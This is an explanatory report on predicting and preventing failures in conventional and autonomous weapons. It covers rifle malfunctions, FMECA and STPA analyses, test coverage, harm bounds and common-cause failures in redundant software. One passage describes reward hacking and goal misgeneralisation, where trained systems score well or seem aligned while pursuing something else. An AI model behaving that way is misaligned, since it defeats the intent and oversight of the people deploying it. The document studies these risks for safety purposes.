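# Predicting and preventing failure in conventional and autonomous weapons

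## What counts as a weapon failure, and what it means to predict one

Weapon reliability is the field of engineering that studies how often weapons fail, why they fail and what keeps them working. Engineers developed its methods for rifles, shells and missiles. These are conventional weapons, meaning that a person chooses the target and the weapon works mainly by mechanical, chemical or electrical means. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) includes the Harpy, a munition that loiters over a wide area and attacks radars, in this category. Armies want both kinds of weapon to do what is needed and nothing else, but the two tend to fail in different ways.

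When a spent cartridge case sticks in the chamber of a soldier's rifle, the rifle stops firing. Part of the mechanism has not worked as its designers intended. The soldier knows at once, and an armourer can check whether dirt, a worn part or a bad cartridge caused the jam.

Now suppose a drone carries a program meant to find and attack troop carriers. A bus comes down the road with luggage piled on its roof. The camera is clean, the processor works, and the code runs as written, but the program classifies the bus as a troop carrier and the drone attacks it. A technician who took apart an identical drone would find nothing to replace, even though that drone would have attacked the same bus from the same spot.

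A weapon can fail by not functioning, as the rifle did, or by functioning as built but producing the wrong result, as the drone did. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that engineers already distinguish between these two kinds of failure when they design safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure people or do other serious harm. Functional safety standards deal with faults and breakdowns. ISO 21448, a separate standard for road vehicles, deals with systems that operate as intended but meet situations beyond their abilities, or that people misuse in foreseeable ways.

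Both problems occur in old and new weapons. A drone's motor can seize, and anti-radiation missiles, which have been around for decades, can hit the wrong target while working perfectly. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* explains that such a missile locks onto the strongest radio source within its search cone and destroys it, generally without being able to distinguish a civilian transmitter from a military one. If both are present, it may well hit the civilian one. The article calls this "predictable misbehavior" and blames whoever fired the missile there.

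### Reliability, predictability and two sorts of fault

Reliability is the probability that a system does its stated task, in stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. Changing any of these can change the figure. An imaginary rifle that stops twice in a thousand rounds on a clean range has a reliability of 0.998 per round. Over a thirty-round magazine, its reliability is 0.998 to the 30th power, or about 0.94, provided that one stoppage does not make another more likely. Neither figure holds in a dust storm. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets American policy on AI in national security, defines reliability more loosely, without the probability, as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". It uses a separate term, robustness, for holding up in varied circumstances, including those outside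 the intended conditions.

Predictability is how well people can foresee what a system will do in given conditions, including when it will fail. A highly reliable system is not necessarily predictable. A rifle that always jams in deep sand is unreliable there but predictable, and a soldier who knows this will cover the action or take a different rifle. A program that misidentifies one vehicle in ten thousand is reliable by most standards, but people can't keep it away from the vehicle it will misidentify unless they know beforehand which one that is.

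Much of the traditional work on reliability concerns random failures, which come from wear, damage or chance variation between parts and so affect different copies at different times. A systematic fault lies in the design, code or training, so every copy has it, and it causes failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. Scharre describes how eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific crossed the international date line and all their onboard computer systems shut down. The air force nearly lost the aircraft. The cause was the software they shared, not wear.

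Rifles have systematic faults too, since a badly shaped extractor will be in every rifle of that model. But software does not wear out, so its failure rate depends on what faults it has and how often it meets the conditions that trigger them. Suppose the targeting program attacks every bus with a loaded roof in low sunlight, and such a bus turns up in one engagement out of ten thousand. Testers who sampled those conditions faithfully would put the failure rate at about one in ten thousand. If the drone is then sent to a district where such buses turn up in one engagement out of fifty, the rate rises two-hundredfold, even though the drone has not changed.

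### Written rules and learned behaviour

Systematic faults are easier or harder to foresee depending on how engineers made the software. In rule-based software, programmers write the instructions, such as to steer towards a signal if it lies in a certain band and exceeds a certain strength. Anyone with the code can read the rule and, in principle, work out its consequences.

In practice, modern weapons can have too much code for testers to find every error. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the better rate it would have roughly 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though many might be harmless. NASA eliminated the errors in the space shuttle's code, but the shuttle had only about 500,000 lines, and Scharre, writing in 2016, thought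 the process too labour-intensive for much larger programs. Surprises can also come from parts that each work correctly but interact in ways no tester tried.

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules written by programmers. The National Academies describe one common training method, supervised learning. Engineers collect many examples, such as photographs, and give each a label, such as "pedestrian". A training procedure then fits a model that maps the photographs to their labels, and the finished model applies the same mapping to new photographs. The mapping is stored in the model's internal numbers, and even the model's designers may be unable to tell from those numbers which features of an image determine the label.

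The mistakes can be strange as well as hidden. Scharre describes an experiment in which Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune tested networks that identified ordinary objects about as well as people do. When shown images that looked to people like static or wavy lines, the networks classed them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. The researchers had made those images to fool the networks, so the result gives no error rate for ordinary scenes, and the networks of 2015 are long out of date. The kind of error still matters. An officer can guess, without running a test, that a human spotter may confuse a bus with a troop carrier at dusk or at long range, but human experience is a poor guide to where a learned component will go wrong.

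### What American policy counts as a failure

The US Department of Defense's definition of failure appears to fit both of the opening cases. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines failure as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", and includes a system's inability "to perform as intended or designed". The directive does not cover rifles, but a jam would plainly meet the definition. The drone performed as designed but not as intended. The directive's list of causes suggests that this is enough, because it includes decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", which can cause failure without breaking anything. The list also includes human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, coding errors, degraded communications, signal jamming, and cyber-attacks or tampering in the supply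 chain.

Human Rights Watch (2023), which has long campaigned against these weapons, points out that the 2023 text repeats the list of causes from the original 2012 directive. According to the National Academies, a network called AlexNet made deep learning the leading approach to image recognition in 2012. The list includes coding errors but not training errors. It is open-ended, so the omission leaves no legal gap, but a reviewer who used the list as a checklist could miss the most likely reason for the attack on the bus.

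A separate entry defines the harm itself, an unintended engagement, as the use of force against people or objects "that commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of American operations. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 definition, which Scharre quotes, referred to force "resulting in damage". The 2023 definition omits that phrase, so an attack on the bus that missed would seem to count as well, which is an improvement for anyone who wants to learn from near misses.

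Whether an attack counts as a failure depends on what people intended, which is harder to determine for an autonomous weapon. The operator of an ordinary missile intends to hit a particular vehicle, whereas the operator of the drone intended to hit troop carriers in a certain area and never considered the bus. Calling the attack unintended means that the operator, on seeing the bus, would not have counted it as a troop carrier. Testers therefore need a description of the permitted targets that is clear enough to settle such cases before anyone fires.

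Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. A drone that refused every doubtful target would spare the bus but also let real troop carriers through, which is also a failure to do its stated task.

These definitions may change soon. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but the department does not appear to have published one by early December. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people still disagree about what the terms cover. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for widening them considerably, so that the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides what to strike would count as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, an error in the targeting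 program would be a weapon failure even if the missile were an ordinary one.

### Whether reliability is still the right standard

In April 2016 the ethicist Wendell Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, told delegates to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that "traditional engineering standards of reliability no longer suffice" for increasingly autonomous machines. He accepted that testing and field experience can give a degree of certainty about automated weapons, and that old, poorly maintained systems become less reliable in a familiar way. But he considered autonomous systems different because they are complex adaptive systems, which occasionally act unpredictably even when nobody has made a mistake.

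He argued that only exhaustive testing could establish whether such a system will behave unpredictably, and that such testing is very costly, if not impossible. Each repair or new feature can change the system's behaviour, so testing has to start over. A system that keeps learning in the field changes even without repairs, and constant retesting is not feasible. He concluded that states should adopt a broad prohibition, with perhaps a few exceptions.

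Wallach's definition of predictability holds up better than the points about repairs, continual learning and exhaustive testing. The point about repairs is true of any large program, with or without a learned component. The point about continual learning applies only if a weapon's makers let it go on learning; engineers can also train a component, freeze it and test the frozen version. No army has exhaustively tested a rifle either, so requiring exhaustive testing does not by itself distinguish autonomous weapons from conventional ones. Under Wallach's definition, a system is predictable if the anticipated behaviour occurs within its task limits and yields the intended result. The drone that attacked the bus would pass a check of whether its parts worked, but it would not meet this definition.

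Scharre, writing two months earlier, put the matter in a form that engineers can use. He knew the official side well: according to the introduction to Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), he had led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive. Effective control over an autonomous system, in his account, needs two things:

- The operator can accurately predict the system's behaviour in the place where it is used, including its limitations and the conditions under which it will fail.
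- The operator can take corrective action when the system departs from what the operator intended.

A failure is then a loss of effective control, whether or not any part has broken. The risk depends on how likely that loss is and how much damage the system can do before it stops or someone corrects it.

Prediction and correction can to some extent substitute for each other. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, so controlling it depends entirely on predicting where it will land. A household thermostat can malfunction all day while its owner is out, but it can do little harm in that time. The difficult case is a weapon that is hard to predict, hard to stop and heavily armed. The White House memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, but its list of definitions does not include predictability.

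Scharre also argues that a complex autonomous system may behave predictably and safely under most operating conditions, contrary to the common complaint that such systems are simply unpredictable. But nobody can confidently verify its behaviour under all conditions, so its operators are unsure under which ones it stops being safe. Suppose the drone spends six months attacking troop carriers in open country without a mistake. Its crew has learned a great deal about how it handles troop carriers there, but almost nothing about how it handles loaded buses. Their confidence in it has still grown, and they may well trust it in town too.

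*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* answers critics of autonomous weapons by denying that a weapon has a reliability of its own. If a rifle is rated from 0 to 1, with jams as the only failure that counts, it will probably score higher in a laboratory than in a temperate forest, lower in a tropical forest, and lower still in a swamp or a sandy desert. The same rifle's rating changes again when its user is a trained marine who keeps sand out of the breech and regularly clears what gets in. The article therefore argues that we should ask whether a system is reliable for a given task when a particular user employs it. An autonomous weapon also has users, including the people who maintain it, arm it, troubleshoot its software and choose where to send it. The fair comparison is therefore between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones, rather than between a machine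 and a human tested separately.

This point is correct but limited, and it applies to manufacturers and critics alike. A manufacturer's claim that a targeting program is 99% accurate, or a critic's claim that such programs are unreliable, means little until someone specifies where the program is used, against what and by whom. Engineers had already covered part of this by including "stated conditions" in the definition, and the article adds the user.

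But a skilled user helps only where someone knows what to look out for. The marine can see sand and knows what it does to a rifle. A commander can learn the anti-radiation missile's rule in a minute and has little excuse for firing it near a civilian transmitter. With the bus, neither the crew nor the designers may know that roof luggage in low sunlight matters, and being careful can't make up for that. The article responds to the worry about opaque systems by pointing to combat dogs, which can be highly reliable even though nobody can inspect their minds. That is a fair answer to anyone who demands full transparency, but it is less reassuring about drones, because a dog's handler is usually close enough to call it off and one dog's bad habit does not appear in all the others at once.

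A reliability programme divides the work of predicting and preventing failure into tasks, roughly in this order:

1. Engineers list the ways in which the weapon can fail, a rifle's stoppages among them.
2. Designers add backups, so that the loss of one part does not disable the whole.
3. Testers measure how often the weapon fails before troops receive it.
4. Troops and technicians clean, inspect and replace parts to prevent failures in service.
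5. Users notice a failure when it happens, and stop it or clear it.
6. Investigators find the cause and correct the other weapons that share it.
7. Officials decide, on the evidence from all of this, whether the weapon may enter service or stay there.

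## Listing the ways a weapon can fail

A rifle repeats the same short sequence for every shot, so engineers can list its possible failures by asking what could go wrong at each step. *Rifle and Carbine* (2016), the U.S. Department of the Army's training manual for the M16 rifle and the shorter M4, calls this sequence the "cycle of function" and divides it into eight steps. The weapon malfunctions when it does not complete one of these steps correctly.

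1. Feeding: the magazine brings a cartridge up to the entrance of the chamber. The bolt may ride over the cartridge instead of pushing it out of the magazine (a bolt override), or stop before it is all the way forward (a failure to feed).
2. Chambering: the bolt pushes the cartridge into the chamber. If an unfired cartridge is already there, the new one jams behind it, which is a double feed.
3. Locking: lugs on the bolt grip the metal around the chamber. On these rifles this happens as the cartridge goes home, so a bolt that stops slightly short fails at both steps. The Army calls this a failure to chamber.
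4. Firing: the hammer falls and sets off the primer. In a failure to fire, the soldier hears a click and no shot follows.
5. Unlocking: the lugs come free. If they stick, the bolt can't travel back. The Army has no separate name for this, but a bolt that seizes on its way back counts as a failure to extract.
6. Extracting: the extractor, a small claw on the bolt, pulls the spent case out of the chamber. If the claw loses its grip, the case stays behind, and this too is a failure to extract.
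7. Ejecting: the case leaves the rifle through a port in the side. In a failure to eject it stays inside, and if it lodges sideways between the bolt and the port it is a stovepipe.
8. Cocking: the trigger parts return to their places for the next shot. If they do not, the trigger feels slack or will not move.

The Army names nine types of malfunction. The only one not listed above is a cartridge that sticks between the bolt and the charging handle, the lever for pulling the bolt back by hand. According to the manual, these are only the most common types, and any other will take longer to diagnose.

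The nine failures do not include a cook-off, in which the heat of the barrel fires a cartridge without anyone touching the trigger. Partly to prevent cook-offs, the rifle's operator's manual, *TM 9-1005-319-10*, limits rapid continuous fire to 140 rounds for the M16, 150 for the M4 and 180 for the M4A1. Someone who asked only how each step could fail to happen would miss this failure, because the rifle does fire, but when it should not.

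Gaps in the list do limited harm, because a soldier whose rifle stops for an unlisted reason still knows that it has stopped, and an armourer can take it apart. Each type of failure also has few causes. For a weapon that will not extract, *TM 9-6920-746-12&P*, an Army maintenance manual for different equipment, gives five checks, from a stuck case through dirt and carbon to a broken extractor or spring, with a fix for each.

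### Ranking the failures

Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) turns a list of possible failures into a table that shows designers what to fix first. The classic version is the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1980). According to IEEE's *Failure Mode Effect & Criticality Analysis (FMECA)*, the department made the method a contract requirement for aerospace and defence programmes, and civil aviation and nuclear power later adopted it.

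Analysts break the weapon down into assemblies and parts and draw diagrams of what depends on what. They then check each item against a standard set of conditions, such as operating too early (as in a cook-off), failing to operate on time, failing to stop, working intermittently and losing output. They record each failure mode in a row of the table, with columns for the item and its function, the cause of the failure, the mission phase, the effects at three levels, how the operator would notice the failure, what would compensate for it, and its severity.

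A failure's severity category reflects its worst potential consequence. Category I failures may cause death or the loss of the weapon system. Category II failures may cause severe injury, or major damage that makes the mission fail. Category III failures may cause minor injury, or minor damage that delays or weakens the mission. Category IV failures only require unscheduled repairs.

Where analysts have data on failure rates, they also calculate a criticality number for each mode:

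C = β × α × λ × t

- λ is the failure rate of the item, per hour or per use.
- α is the share of the item's failures that take this form. If the analysts have listed every mode, the shares add up to one.
- β is the probability that the failure, once it has happened, leads to the loss described by its severity category.
- t is the number of hours or uses in a mission.

In an invented example, suppose that a rifle's bolt and chamber fail once in 5,000 rounds and that a soldier fires 210 rounds. Two fifths of the failures are failures to extract, and a quarter of those failures to extract lose the mission. Then C = 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.0002 × 210 = 0.0042, or about four lost missions in a thousand. Real figures also call for caution. The Department of Defense warned that the numbers rest on subjective judgements and should be used only to set relative priorities.

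The other entries for this row come from experience with the rifle. Army Study Guide, a website for soldiers, lists short recoil and a fouled or corroded chamber as the most common causes on the M16A2, and a damaged extractor or weak spring as other possible causes. It treats the failure as extremely serious because a live round may remain in the chamber, and the rifle could explode if the bolt drives a second round into the primer of the first. That justifies Category II, although an analyst considering a soldier in a firefight with a rifle that has stopped working might choose Category I.

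The same row is much harder to complete for an attack drone's camera seeker, the part that finds targets in the camera's images. A seeker trained to find missile launchers might, for example, mistake a bus for one.

| Column | Rifle: failure to extract | Seeker: takes a bus for a missile launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Bolt and chamber | Target classifier |
| Function | Remove the spent case | Pick out launchers and ignore everything else |
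| Cause | Short recoil, fouled chamber, damaged extractor, weak spring | Blank: no part is faulty, and nobody knows which features of the image matter |
| Mission phase | Firing | Search and attack |
| Local effect | Case stays in the chamber | Wrong label |
| Effect one level up | Next cartridge jams behind it | Drone steers at the bus |
| End effect | Rifle stops | People on the bus die |
| How the operator notices | Rifle stops, and the case is visible | Blank: every instrument reads as normal |
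| What compensates | Clearing drill, tools, second weapon | Abort command, if someone is watching and the radio link works |
| Severity | II | I |
| β | 0.25 | Close to 1 if nobody can abort |
| α | 0.4 | Blank: needs a full list of the classifier's errors |
| λ | 0.0002 per round | Blank: depends on what the drone meets |
| t | 210 rounds | Number of objects seen, unknown beforehand |

An operator with a live picture might recognise the bus, which would partly fill the detection column, and engineers may work out the cause after an accident. The blanks for λ and α are harder to fill, because λ changes with the district the drone flies over, and α is a share of a total that is unknown without a full list of errors.

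The completed columns are still useful because they show that one wrong label, if nothing catches it, is enough to kill people. The standard calls this a single failure point and requires analysts to list all such points separately, so even a half-completed row gives a designer reason to add a check between the label and the attack. The standard also states that it does not apply to software. Its limits here are a problem only if someone submits a completed worksheet as proof that the drone's failures are known.

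### Why the list stays open for software

FMECA analysts normally treat each failure as the only one in the system. They consider combinations of failures mainly where one would go unnoticed or where a backup exists. This simplification is reasonable when parts break rarely and independently, but software can fail even when no part has broken.

F-22 fighters lost their computer systems when they crossed the international date line, and the pilots got back to Hawaii by following their tanker aircraft. An analyst could have written a row for each computer on the aircraft, describing what would happen if it lost power or sent no data. None of those rows would have covered working computers on an aircraft whose longitude had just switched from west to east and whose date had jumped by a day. The fighters' route crossed the date line, but nobody had listed the crossing as something that could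 shut down a computer.

Software can also fail because of how its parts interact. Ten modules with five possible states each have only fifty states to check individually, but 5 to the 10th power, or 9,765,625, joint states. A combination may be dangerous even when each module is doing something ordinary. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that such interactions can stay hidden from operators, especially where there is no slack between the parts. Its example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their understanding of the plant.

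Requirements can be wrong too. Suppose a drone's specification requires it to continue an attack if it loses radio contact, so that enemy jamming cannot protect the target. The programmers implement this correctly. An operator then sees the drone heading for a bus and switches off the transmitter to try to stop it. The drone continues its attack, as specified, so tests against the specification would not have revealed the problem.

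UNIDIR drew up a chart of possible causes of failure after a meeting of experts in April 2016. Besides coding errors and jamming, it includes civilian objects that look like targets, surroundings that change after launch, users who find new uses for the weapon, and enemies who learn to manipulate its behaviour. These are good prompts for a design review, but there are too many civilian objects that look like targets, such as buses, to list them all.

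### Learned components and the counting of conditions

How fully engineers can list a weapon's possible failures depends on how it chooses its targets. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler and Lushenko (2025) argue that regulators should treat weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions separately from conventional autonomous weapons, partly because the AI-based weapons are unreliable in unfamiliar environments. The distinction is useful here because engineers can list an anti-radiation missile's mistakes from its targeting rule, but they can't do this for a learned classifier, which has no such rule.

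The National Academies explain why more data does not solve this. The data used to train and check a learned component are in effect its specification, and nobody can collect data for every possible input. Even a 32-by-32 image in which each dot is either black or white has 2^1,024 possible forms, a number with 309 digits. Engineers therefore have to assume that the component behaves smoothly, so that it also classifies an image lying between two training images of buses as a bus. This assumption often holds, but not everywhere, and the exceptions can be odd. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

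Testers therefore list conditions instead of images. Twenty conditions with two values each, such as day or night, wet or dry road, and loaded or empty roof, combine in 2 to the 20th power, or 1,048,576, ways. Testing every combination at one flight an hour, around the clock, would take almost 120 years.

Pairwise testing takes fewer tests because it only requires every pair of values to occur together in at least one test. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, and each pair has four joint settings (both on, both off, only the first on, or only the second on), which makes 760 pairs of values. A single test covers 190 of them, and eight well-chosen tests cover all 760.

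Eight tests can cover every on-off combination of any two of twenty conditions. Each condition is on in four of the tests, always including the first, and no two conditions have the same set of four. There are 35 such sets, which is more than enough for twenty conditions. Any two conditions are both on in the first test. Because their sets are the same size but not identical, each condition is on in some test where the other is off. The two sets share at least the first test, so together they include at most seven tests, which leaves at least one where both conditions are off.

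Flying eight tests instead of a million is a very good trade if failures depend on only one or two conditions. But four conditions with two settings each have sixteen combinations, and eight tests can cover at most eight of them. If the seeker fails only when the roof is loaded, the sun is low, the road is wet and the bus is facing away, even a plan that covers every pair of settings may never include that combination.

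A simulator that ran one case a second could test all 1,048,576 combinations in about twelve days. The bigger problem is that even a perfect simulator would cover only the conditions someone had thought to include. Roof luggage might not be among them, just as the date line was not on anyone's list for the F-22. Most conditions also have more than two possible values. The sun, for example, can be at any height, and the seeker may fail only within a narrow range of heights.

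One possible remedy is to have the drone detect when it is looking at something new and hold its fire. The National Academies consider novelty detection essential for systems that work in open surroundings, where new kinds of objects will always turn up, but point out that it is imperfect too. A network learns to represent only the features its training required. If all the vehicles in the training data had bare roofs, the network may have learned nothing about roofs, and a bus with a loaded roof might not register as unfamiliar. A novelty detector will prevent some wrong attacks, but it can't show that the list of errors is complete.

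### Listing unsafe actions instead of broken parts

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and works backwards. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it for complex systems in which accidents can happen while every part is working. The *STPA Handbook*, which she and John Thomas published in 2018, divides the work into four steps:

1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them.
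2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including the information that comes back to each controller.
3. They take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. They look for reasons why a controller might take the unsafe action.

The third step uses four standard questions. For the drone's decision to attack, the answers might be these:

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| What if the controller takes the action when it should not? | The drone attacks a bus. |
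| What if the controller does not take the action when it should? | A launcher escapes and fires on a town. |
| What if the action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order? | The drone dives after the launcher has left and an ambulance has parked in its place. |
| What if the action stops too soon or goes on too long? | The drone keeps diving after the operator orders it to abort. |

The analyst finds the attack on the bus by asking the first question, without having to imagine a broken part. The list is also short enough to finish, since a system with ten control actions has only forty cases to consider. The diagram includes the people who command the drone, and the analyst asks the same four questions about their commands. In the radio example, the analysts would have to ask what happens if an abort order never arrives, which might well have exposed the bad requirement.

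The F-22 is a harder test of the method. An analyst would certainly have written down that the computers might stop supplying navigation data in flight. The fourth step would then have called for possible causes, including time or position values that the software was not written to handle. That would have brought the analyst much closer to finding the date line problem than a worksheet about failed parts. Someone would still have had to think of the date line, though, and the method does not guarantee that anyone would.

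In the bus example, STPA's fourth step has the same limitation as FMECA. The analyst can write that the classifier might mistake a civilian vehicle for a launcher, but cannot list the images that would cause the mistake. STPA does not give a probability either, so an official who needs a failure rate has to get it from tests. STPA mainly helps with design. Engineers who accept that the classifier will sometimes be wrong for unknown reasons can require a second condition before any attack, such as a launcher's radio signal or an operator's confirmation.

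### Failures between people and machines

An operator's confirmation helps only if the operator and the machine work well together, and their interaction can fail in its own ways. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to list these failures early in a design. Analysts draw the human and the machine as two loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and mark every point where information passes between them. At each point they ask whether the machine's output might be inaccurate, biased, variable, unstable, badly calibrated about its own uncertainty, or fragile at the edge of its intended conditions. They also ask whether the person will use the output as its designer intended, or will misuse, abuse or ignore it.

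Their worked example is an imaginary AI system that advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings. They based it on an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. If controllers can't understand the system's advice, they may learn to ignore it, even when it is right, or they may follow it anyway. These errors are opposites, so a remedy for one, such as urging controllers to trust the system more, could make the other worse.

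The same questions are worth asking about the drone. If the seeker's label for a vehicle keeps switching between "bus" and "launcher" as the camera moves, an operator may start ignoring labels altogether. Larwood and colleagues say their classification is not exhaustive. They illustrate the method but don't compare it with others, so it is not yet clear whether the method finds failures an experienced team would miss.

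An earlier study dealt more directly with weapons. In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) studied AI aids for air and missile defence. They divided an engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and checking whether the target was destroyed, and listed what could go wrong at each stage, much as the Army does for the rifle. They listed nine failures for sensing, including mistaking a friendly aircraft for a threat. In one of their examples, an enemy repeatedly sends small swarms of harmless drones until the system learns to class them as harmless, then sends an armed swarm that looks the same.

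The stages give the list a sensible order, but the entries describe results, and most causes go under broad labels such as "AI/ML programming". That label would cover the bus, the bear in the snow and any undiscovered error. It helps a manager assign responsibility for a problem but gives a tester little idea of what to try.

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes more specific mechanisms. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure used to train it without doing what its designers wanted. Another is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system that seemed to have learned the right goal pursues a different one in new circumstances. These matter most for systems trained to plan and act, and less for classifiers that only label images. Knowing the mechanism helps engineers choose tests, but they still cannot predict from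 it which street or vehicle will trigger a failure.

Putting a person in charge does not necessarily shorten the list. UNIDIR cites aerospace research in which more automation sometimes increased the operator's workload and made it hard to understand what the machine was doing. An analyst who lists "operator aborts the attack" as the remedy for a wrong label should therefore add rows for an operator who is distracted, trusts the label or has too little time.

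### Bounding the effects when the causes are unknown

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues observe in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a machine's unpredictability is never boundless, because its hardware and software limit what it can do. For example, we can know that a drone can't fly farther than its battery allows without knowing why it makes mistakes. They treat the warhead, the range and the duration of a mission as separate sources of danger, and suggest that a very unpredictable system might be acceptable under certain conditions if it could do only negligible harm. They also quote the International Committee of the Red Cross, which recommended in 2021 that autonomous weapons be prohibited if people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. This recommendation also concerns effects, although explaining them requires knowing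 some of their causes.

A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for half an hour can reach anything within 50 kilometres, an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. Suppose instead that it flies to a chosen point with its warhead locked, and a timer then arms the warhead for only five minutes. The armed drone can get at most 8.3 kilometres from that point, so the danger area shrinks to about 220 square kilometres. If it has one small warhead, the worst direct result is one explosion somewhere in that area, whether buses, snow or something unforeseen confuses the classifier.

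Whether this bound is good enough depends on what is in the area. It may be enough over open sea or a stretch of front that civilians have left. Over a town, it means that the drone will destroy at most one bus or one hospital ward, which is unlikely to be acceptable. The commander still has to find out who is in the area, and that may change while the drone is in the air.

Some limits can also fail. No software error can exceed the physical limits set by the battery and warhead, but a geofence, a boundary programmed into the drone, depends on the drone knowing its position. An enemy can move the boundary by feeding the drone false satellite signals. The National Academies warn that a learned component will also make errors when judging whether the drone is still within its permitted conditions. A simple timer that cuts power to the warhead is a better choice, partly because engineers can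 apply FMECA to it, listing the ways it can fail and measuring how often each occurs.

Tight limits make the weapon less useful. With the five-minute timer, the drone can search only about one thirty-sixth of the area it could otherwise have searched, and an army trying to hit radars that seldom switch on will want long flights over wide areas. The calculation also leaves out some effects. Simmons-Edler and Lushenko include unanticipated escalation among the risks of AI-powered weapons, and a small warhead that hits the wrong country's patrol boat could start a crisis far more serious than the explosion itself.

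Finally, the bound on harm from one drone has to be multiplied by the number launched. An army that launches 200 drones over different towns has accepted up to 200 wrong explosions. The drones share one classifier, so whatever deceives one may deceive the rest on the same evening. Rifles have no such shared part, so it would be absurd to plan for 200 of them jamming in the same minute.

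## Adding backups, and why identical copies fail together

A common way to protect against a part failing is to add a second part that can do the same job. If each part fails once in 100 uses, and the failure of one does not make the other more likely to fail, both will fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of uses, or once in 10,000. With a third part, all three will fail together once in a million.

The way the designer connects the parts determines which failures become rarer. A drone that can run on either of two batteries loses power only if both die. Two target classifiers would be more useful if the drone attacked only when both labeled an object as a missile launcher. It would attack a bus only if both mistook it for a launcher, but either classifier could also block an attack on a real launcher by failing to recognize it. If each misses one launcher in ten, independently of the other, the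 pair will miss 19% of launchers (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

Parts often do not fail independently. Two batteries in the same compartment can freeze on the same night, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The simplest way to allow for this is the beta factor (β), the share of a part's failures whose cause affects all the parts at once. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, apply it to control systems in nuclear power plants. If one part fails with probability Q, the shared failures have probability βQ and the independent ones (1 − β)Q. The chance of losing both of two parts is then about

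βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

For parts that each fail once in 100 uses, this gives the following results:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both of two parts fail | All of three parts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

If the parts share a tenth of their failures, the pair fails about ten times as often as it would if their failures were independent, and a third part adds almost no protection. The bottom row describes computers that run the same program on the same data, so the backup gives no protection against a fault in the program.

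Shorthill and colleagues describe a scoring method for hardware in which even the worst marks for separation, testing and other defences give a β of only 0.3. For software they raised the maximum to 0.999. They had little data on shared software failures, so the new scale rests largely on judgement. They also point out that copies of a program may not all fail together if they receive different inputs.

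### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Separately written programs might not share faults. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them side by side and uses the majority's answer. By the 1980s, some designers were running two programs and comparing them. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap controls disconnected if two programs' outputs differed by too much. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways turned signals red when two programs disagreed.

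A comparison like this cannot reveal a mistake that both programs make. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, and John Knight tested how often that happens. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. It had to check fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of echoes would fit inside a circle of a given radius.

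The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases. They compared each program's 241 outputs per case with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A single wrong output counted as a failure.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on only about 700 of the million cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance.

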